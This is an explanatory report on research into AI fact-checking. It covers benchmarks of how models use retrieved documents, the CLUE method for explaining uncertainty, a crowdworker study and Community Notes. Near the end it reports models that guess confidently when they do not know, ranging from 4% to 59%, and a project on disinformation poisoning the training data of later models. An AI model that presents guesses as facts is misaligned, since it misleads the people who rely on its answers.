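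The researchers used CounterFact, DRUID and Natural Questions (questions paired with Wikipedia passages). Some documents were relevant, some contradicted the model's memory and some were irrelevant. A model scored a point if it followed a relevant or conflicting document, or kept its original answer when the document was irrelevant.

Rewording the prompt, retraining, and suppressing the attention heads that draw on memory each produced near-perfect scores on CounterFact's conflicting documents. None brought comparable improvements on Natural Questions or DRUID, where net gains averaged over the types of document were close to zero. Techniques that made models better at following relevant documents tended to make them worse at ignoring irrelevant ones, and vice versa.

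Having the model judge relevance separately helped most with irrelevant documents. With this technique, one Qwen model ignored irrelevant documents in DRUID 94% of the time, but the test set has only about 17 of them.

The scoring also rewards a model for following a document that is wrong. If the councillor's article was the only evidence that bus fares had doubled, a model that agreed with it would get full marks. A fact-checking model has to weigh documents against each other, but CUB gave the models only one document at a time.

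### Can a model explain why it is unsure?

When documents disagree, a fact-checker needs to know what they disagree about. The fact-checkers in the project's interview study found a confidence percentage alone of little use. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025) introduces CLUE to explain why a model is uncertain.

Suppose a model has to check the claim that bus fares have doubled against a notice from the bus company that the single fare is rising "from 20 to 30 kroner" and the article quoting the councillor. CLUE first measures the model's uncertainty by calculating the entropy of the probabilities *p* of the three labels "supports", "refutes" and "neutral", which is the sum of −*p* log *p*. If one label has 98% and the others 1% each, the entropy is about 0.11. If all three are equally likely, it is about 1.10, the maximum.

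Next, CLUE finds phrases that the model connected. It picks the attention head in the model's last layer that matters most to the answer, and measures how strongly this head links each word in one text to each word in another. An algorithm groups strongly linked words, and neighbouring words within a group become a phrase. CLUE does this between the claim and each document, and between the two documents. Another model, GPT-4o, labels each pair of phrases as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated.

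Finally, CLUE puts the three highest-scoring pairs into a prompt, and the original model generates a verdict and an explanation of how the pairs affect its certainty. For the bus claim, the explanation might be that "doubled" in the article agrees with the claim, that "from 20 to 30 kroner" disagrees with it, and that this conflict makes the model less certain. A second version of CLUE also sharply reduces the weight of all words outside these pairs in 100 of the model's attention heads while it generates the text.

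The researchers tested both versions on Qwen2.5-14B, Gemma-2-9B and OLMo-2-13B, using 600 examples each from DRUID and HealthVer, a dataset of health claims. As a baseline, they prompted the same models to find the important phrases themselves and explain their uncertainty.

The researchers measured faithfulness by adapting Siegel and colleagues' test of inserted words to track changes in the model's uncertainty instead of its probabilities. The baseline scored between −0.13 and −0.03 across the six combinations of model and dataset, so its explanations mentioned influential words slightly less often than unimportant ones. CLUE scored between 0.005 and 0.089 without steering, and between 0.020 and 0.102 with it.

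CLUE did better than the baseline every time, but its scores were close to zero on a scale that goes up to 1. With steering, four of the six scores were statistically significant. But the calculation treats 12 altered versions of the same example as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

The choice of model may matter more than the method. On HealthVer, a small DeepSeek model trained to reason step by step scored higher with the baseline prompt (0.12) than any of the other three models did with CLUE in the main experiment. CLUE with steering raised the DeepSeek model's score to 0.18.

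Sun and colleagues also checked 150 pairs of phrases by hand and found that GPT-4o had labelled 86% of them correctly. Of the 21 pairs with wrong labels, 13 ended up in the explanations. In 35 of the 150 pairs, at least one phrase was incomplete or too vague, such as "D" instead of "vitamin D".

Twelve people then ranked explanations for 40 claims. Each claim had three explanations, two from different versions of CLUE and one from the baseline, so random choices would have put a CLUE explanation first 67% of the time. The participants ranked one first 73% of the time for helpfulness and 68% of the time for overall quality, which the paper presents as roughly twice the baseline's share. The average ranks for overall quality were also close, at 1.91 and 1.93 for the two versions of CLUE and 1.97 for the baseline, where 1 is best.

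The raters hardly agreed with one another either. Of the 20 agreement scores, 16 were below 0.1 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). The ratings are therefore weak evidence that people prefer CLUE's explanations, and they don't show whether the explanations help anyone catch a mistake.

### Do explanations help people catch wrong verdicts?

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, tested this with 208 crowdworkers. Each participant saw eight claims from DRUID. For each claim, they were given an AI verdict, a certainty percentage and two evidence documents they could click to open, and had up to five minutes to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

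The researchers varied whether the AI's verdicts were correct (half were), whether its certainty was above or below 50%, and which type of explanation participants saw. Every participant saw all four combinations of correctness and certainty, but only one type of explanation. One group of 70 got explanations of the AI's uncertainty, which Qwen2.5-14B wrote using CLUE. A second group of 69 got ordinary explanations of the verdict from the same model. The other 69 got a sentence that only repeated the verdict and the certainty percentage.

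One claim was that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. The AI labelled it false with 31% certainty. According to the verdict explanation, the claim came from a distorted quotation, and a windmill on a good site could generate that much energy within three years. The uncertainty explanation listed matching and conflicting phrases, including the fragment "expended to", which it matched with "invested in building".

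| | Uncertainty explanation | Verdict explanation | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct verdicts | 71% | 76% | 73% |
| Accepted wrong verdicts | 32% | 39% | 36% |
| Opened all the evidence | 55% | 57% | 83% |
| Rated the explanations' helpfulness (1–5) | 3.8 | 3.9 | 3.3 |

The explanations did not measurably reduce people's acceptance of wrong verdicts. The group with uncertainty explanations accepted the fewest, but the differences between groups were small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.307 in a direct test in Sun's thesis). The study had enough participants to detect medium-sized effects reliably but could have missed a small one.

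Accuracy barely differed either. All three groups made the right decision 68% to 70% of the time, either accepting a correct verdict or declining a wrong one. The certainty percentage shown next to the verdict had a clearer effect. Participants accepted 63% of the high-certainty verdicts and 47% of the low-certainty ones.

Participants who got an explanation were less likely to open all the evidence, and they rated the explanations as more helpful than the bare restatement. These participants may have saved some reading without making noticeably worse decisions. Warren and colleagues had expected uncertainty explanations to be more useful than verdict explanations, but they did no better on any measure. One participant in the uncertainty group called some of the explanations "very contradictory and confused".

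Participants reported using the evidence in 68% of their decisions, more than any other source of information, and only three of the 208 never opened a document. In earlier studies where AI answers linked to outside websites, only 10% to 28% of people clicked the links. Putting the documents next to the verdict probably helped, though the task also encouraged careful checking.

According to Sun's thesis, participants accepted the AI's advice less often when they reported using the evidence. They may have opened the documents because they already doubted the verdict. Every group had access to the evidence, so the experiment can't show how many more wrong verdicts people would have accepted without it.

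The researchers removed the names of the sources so that participants' opinions of particular outlets would not affect the results, and told them to treat all the evidence as reasonably reliable. Participants complained about this and looked for other signs of quality. Some trusted documents more if they contained statistics. A professional would first ask who published the document and might reject it on those grounds, so the experiment left out a large part of the job.

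The participants were not fact-checkers, and they could not search for more evidence. The tool they saw was wrong half the time, and people may check less carefully when a tool is usually right. The researchers had also lightly edited the explanations, adding any missing information about the phrases and the certainty score, so unedited explanations might have been less helpful. The experiment did not compare more faithful explanations with less faithful ones, so it does not show whether greater faithfulness would help people catch more errors.

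## What does Augenstein say about the risks of language models, and what does the evidence show?

Some of Augenstein's views on misinformation and language models come from an interview and talks she gave alone, and others from papers she wrote with many colleagues. Two of those papers, with 18 and 16 authors, list names alphabetically, so hers comes first regardless of how much she contributed.

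### Checking posts before they appear

In *Healthy democracies are threatened by false information*, a University of Copenhagen interview dated 5 October 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Augenstein discussed falsehoods that people spread. She said that it is far better to check facts before publication, because people rarely change their minds once they have read something untrue. She thought social media companies already had the technology to check posts with algorithms. The obstacle was money, because false posts also bring in traffic that the companies want to keep. It would therefore take "enormous political muscle" to make them check everything first.

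Augenstein did not expect algorithms to be enough. She wanted journalists and politicians to check their own claims, and regretted that the Danish broadcaster DR had cancelled its programme *Detektor*. Her only suggestion for countering deliberate disinformation, such as Russian attempts to influence elections, was to fight false content whenever it appears. She was most hopeful about teaching people to read critically. She said young people were already better at spotting misinformation because they are more used to being online, but the interview contains no evidence for this.

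Checking everything first would block many true posts, even with an accurate algorithm. Suppose a platform receives a million posts a day, of which 20,000 are false, and the algorithm judges 95% of each kind correctly. It would stop 19,000 false posts and 49,000 true ones. Augenstein, Bakker and colleagues (2025) complain in *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* that existing AI moderation often flags harmless posts and still misses harmful ones.

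The evidence may also not be online, as with the new price of the monthly bus pass. Checking a claim often means contacting an expert or a witness, according to the same paper. An algorithm that can't do this might block the first passenger who complains about the price.

Platforms already screen posts before they appear, but mainly for severe harms such as calls for violence or the sexual exploitation of children. Such harms are usually evident from the post itself. A false post about bus fares looks the same as a true one, so the algorithm has to find outside evidence to check it.

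Mistakenly putting a warning label on a post does less damage than mistakenly blocking it. Augenstein and colleagues cite studies in which fact-checkers' labels made people less likely to believe and share false posts, even if they distrusted fact-checkers. But they note that most people who engage with a post do so before anyone has checked it. Augenstein therefore has a good reason to want early checks, even if blocking posts automatically would be too crude.

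### Fluent, confident and wrong

A year after the interview, chatbots had themselves become a source of false claims. *Factuality Challenges in the Era of Large Language Models* (Augenstein, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) sets out the risks and possible remedies. The journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a later version in 2024. The 18 authors include computer scientists, a Meta researcher and people from fact-checking organisations. The ERC grant supported Augenstein's part.

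They worry most that a model writes false statements as fluently and confidently as true ones. People tend to treat fluent writing as a sign of truth, so they lose a cue they normally use to spot falsehoods. They may also trust a chatbot on a subject it is less reliable on because it did well on another, which psychologists call a halo effect. One American lawyer gave a court a list of cases that ChatGPT had invented.

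Citing sources doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The paper cites a study of search engines that write their own answers, in which nearly half of the sentences had no citation. The citations that did appear supported their sentences only about three-quarters of the time. Fact-checkers also have a harder time finding errors in private chats, because they usually learn of a false claim when it spreads in public.

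Models also go out of date. A chatbot trained before 2019 would have no information about COVID-19 but might still answer questions about it. In *Detecting Factual Errors of Language Models*, a talk at the European Commission, Augenstein (2025) showed a table from the journal version that lists outdated knowledge as a separate problem.

The other risk the paper discusses is deliberate deception, which language models make easier. Fact-checkers look for claims that spread widely, so they would probably notice a false post that reached 10,000 people. If a model wrote 1,000 versions of it and each reached ten people, the claim would have just as many readers, but no single post would stand out. Models can also imitate the style of a particular journalist or run fake profiles. Researchers had already found a network of ChatGPT-driven accounts on Twitter that replied to one another and made fake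 news sources look popular.

These examples show that such deception is possible and that some people have tried it, but not how many people it persuades. The paper's most serious example of harm is a correlation between online misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines and lower vaccination rates, which doesn't establish how much of the difference the misinformation caused.

Augenstein and colleagues propose many remedies and are frank about the weaknesses of most of them:

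| Remedy | How it would help | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the model retrieved documents | The model can use current, outside information | Needs good retrieval at a large scale, and thorough testing |
| Editing facts in the model's weights | Corrects an error without retraining the model | Facts that follow from the edited one may stay wrong |
| Detecting or watermarking AI text | Readers know what a machine wrote | Detectors often fail, and watermarks are easy to get around |
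| Regulation | Sets rules for risky uses and for labelling | People who misuse open models can ignore it |
| Public education | Users learn to check what a chatbot tells them | They may also stop trusting reliable sources |

Factual errors in a language model are hard to fix by editing its weights. If someone corrected the price of a bus ticket from 20 to 30 kroner, the model might still answer that ten tickets cost 200 kroner.

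The authors also thought that models could help fact-checkers, for example by transcribing debates or finding new versions of a claim that somebody has already checked. They were more cautious about letting models give verdicts to the public. In one study they cite, ChatGPT's fact-checks did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, even when the fact-checks were accurate. The fact-checks sometimes made people believe false headlines more.

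### How often do models guess?

In 2023, Augenstein and colleagues thought it would be difficult to stop chatbots from sounding too confident, because the models had no good way to measure or express their uncertainty. Three years later, some models are much better at indicating when they don't have an answer, but others still guess about half the time.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a set of questions called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model guessed on the questions it could not answer correctly. The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from Artificial Analysis (November 2026), *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, and the other three come from Artificial Analysis (October 2026), *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*.

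| Model | Developer | Guessed when it did not know |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum effort) | OpenAI | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | Anthropic | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | Google | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% |

These rates are shares of the questions a model did not answer correctly, not of all its answers. If a model answered 60 of 100 questions correctly and guessed on 59% of the other 40, it would give about 24 wrong answers and decline to answer about 16 times. A model with a low rate could still answer fewer questions correctly than one with a high rate.

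The range from 4% to 59% suggests that false confidence isn't inherent to language models. The choice of model therefore matters a great deal to anyone building a fact-checking tool. A journalist can research a gap that is flagged in a model's answer, but may not notice one filled with a guess. The 2023 paper has no comparable figures, so the test can't show how much models have improved since then.

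### Can volunteers replace fact-checkers?

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would end its partnerships with fact-checkers in the United States and let users add notes to misleading posts instead. X, formerly Twitter, had run such a system, Community Notes, since 2021. Volunteers write the notes and rate one another's. A note appears under a post only if enough people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful.

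In their paper on community moderation, Augenstein and colleagues make a fairly strong case for it. Users far outnumber fact-checkers, and volunteers writing under pseudonyms can address claims that would be dangerous for a local journalist to check. Volunteers' notes usually add context instead of giving a verdict, which suits claims that are partly true. For example, a note under a claim that bus fares have doubled could give the old and new prices. Readers in one study trusted notes more than bare warnings, though the study did not test context written by professionals. In another study, politically mixed groups of 20 to 30 people could reach accurate verdicts faster than experts.

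X's system has often been slower than that. One study found that the crowd beat the experts in less than 6% of cases, and another that notes took 15.5 hours on average to appear. The delay is mainly because opponents must agree on a note. They rarely agree on divisive political subjects, so a correct note may never appear. Organised groups can also vote down good notes or push misleading ones. The volunteers work without pay or psychological support, although some of the posts are violent or abusive.

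According to the paper, another, deeper difference is that fact-checkers treat the truth as something to discover from evidence, while Community Notes makes it depend on agreement. In practice the difference is smaller, since fact-checkers often need their colleagues' agreement before they publish. But they are supposed to agree on what the evidence shows, whereas Community Notes volunteers vote on whether a note is helpful.

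The 16 authors recommend combining the work of volunteers and fact-checkers. Volunteers could handle claims that fact-checkers have already checked and flag new ones that need investigation. Fact-checkers could approve good notes that are held up by partisan voting. AI could merge competing notes into a version more people would accept.

In *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?*, a study partly funded by the ERC grant, Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2025) examined the links in volunteers' notes to see how much the volunteers already depend on professionals. They downloaded all 1.5 million notes that volunteers had written on X between January 2021 and January 2025. Of these, 135,000 had been rated "helpful", and 1.3 million had too few ratings for a decision. The researchers removed notes in other languages, notes on posts that were not misleading, and notes about advertising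 and scams, which left 664,000.

They sorted the links in these notes into 13 categories, such as news, government and fact-checking. A link counted as fact-checking if it led to a site on their list of fact-checkers or had a phrase like "fact-check" in its address. They sorted the other common sites by hand and used GPT-4 for the rest.

At least 5% of the notes linked to a fact-checker. The share was 7% among notes rated helpful and 1% among those rated unhelpful. An earlier study had put the overall figure at 1.2%, partly because it used a shorter list of fact-checkers and counted newspapers' fact-checking desks as news. The new figure may be slightly too high because the list includes the entire websites of an Irish news outlet and an Australian university, which also publish material other than fact-checks.

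Borenstein and colleagues then had GPT-4 examine about 8,000 helpful notes. Of those that cited fact-checkers, 44% dealt with a conspiracy theory or another broad narrative, compared with 22% of the others. According to the abstract, notes on such narratives are twice as likely to cite fact-checkers as other sources. That is true only in this sample, because the researchers chose equal numbers of notes with and without such citations. If the same percentages hold for all helpful notes, about 13% of those on broad narratives cite a fact-checker, compared with about 5% of the rest.

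The researchers conclude that volunteers cannot write high-quality notes without relying on professional fact-checkers, but their figures support a weaker claim. Counting links probably underestimates this reliance, since a volunteer may read a fact-check without citing it or cite a newspaper that drew on one. But 93% of helpful notes had no link to a fact-checker, and some volunteers who cited a fact-check could have found the original evidence themselves. Notes are also classed as "helpful" when people with different views like them, which doesn't guarantee that they are accurate.

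To learn whether volunteers could manage alone, researchers would have to compare notes written before and after fact-checkers lost their funding or closed. The study gives good reason to expect that volunteers would struggle with health claims and conspiracy theories, where they cite professional work most. It provides less evidence about the rest of the world, because the researchers left out more than half a million notes in other languages.

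The effect of the notes is also uncertain. Borenstein and colleagues cite one study in which notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 61% on average, and a later study by the same researchers that found no effect on engagement with misinformation.

### Recitation or reasoning?

Augenstein made broader claims about language models in two talks in 2025. The first, *Understanding LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025), was an award lecture on 8 April at an information retrieval conference. The second was the European Commission talk on 25 November. On a slide in both talks, she answered "NO" to the question of whether AGI is emerging (artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks).

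Augenstein said in her slides that language models do well on tests partly because the questions were in their training data, and that their scores drop sharply when the wording changes slightly. She added that they do poorly in languages with little training data and at most types of reasoning, and make many factual errors. She concluded that models are "excellent at recitation, not at reasoning". She cited Bang and colleagues' *A Multitask, Multilingual, Multimodal Evaluation of ChatGPT on Reasoning, Hallucination, and Interactivity* (2023) and Yan and colleagues' *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025), which is about models failing elementary school problems.

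The claim about reasoning is now out of date, because AI models have since helped produce new proofs, which they could not have recited. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder (May 2026) reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (Terence Tao, November 2026) discusses proofs that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge produced with heavy use of AI. These proofs, which computers can check, show that the equations of fluid flow can lead to infinite speeds even without an outside force.

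This doesn't settle the question of AGI, which the slides did not define, or contradict what Augenstein said about factual errors. A model can be good at proofs and still lack facts such as the price of a bus ticket, and the Artificial Analysis figures show that a leading model can still guess when it lacks a fact.

Her explanation for the errors is only partly right, though. In her slides, she attributed them to a lack of access to an outside knowledge base, but her group has found that models can ignore documents they are given. On a closing slide in the April lecture, she also described static facts as harder to correct in models, which is the opposite of what her group found.

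In April, Augenstein had also predicted that making models larger "can only achieve so much", and wondered what the next type of model might be. In Brussels, she ended by asking for continued investment in open science. Companies now do much of the central work on language models and keep their best ones closed, so other researchers can't reproduce the results. Her group could benefit from such funding, but its work also shows why researchers need open models. CLUE, for example, depends on a model's attention weights, which outsiders can't read in a closed model. Augenstein's slides gave OLMo, one of the models in the CLUE experiments, as an example of an open model.

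In January 2026, Augenstein was a guest on a podcast from the European Commission's translation department. The episode covers how language models work and what users can expect from them, according to the Commission's *New episode* (2026). Augenstein also lists talks in February, April and May about how models use parametric and contextual knowledge.

Augenstein's new Danish project on models that learn false information addresses a risk described in the 2023 paper, that disinformation published online will end up in the training data of later models. According to a recruitment notice on the Informatics Europe website, Pepa Atanasova co-leads the project, which aims to develop new theoretical frameworks for the security of language models.
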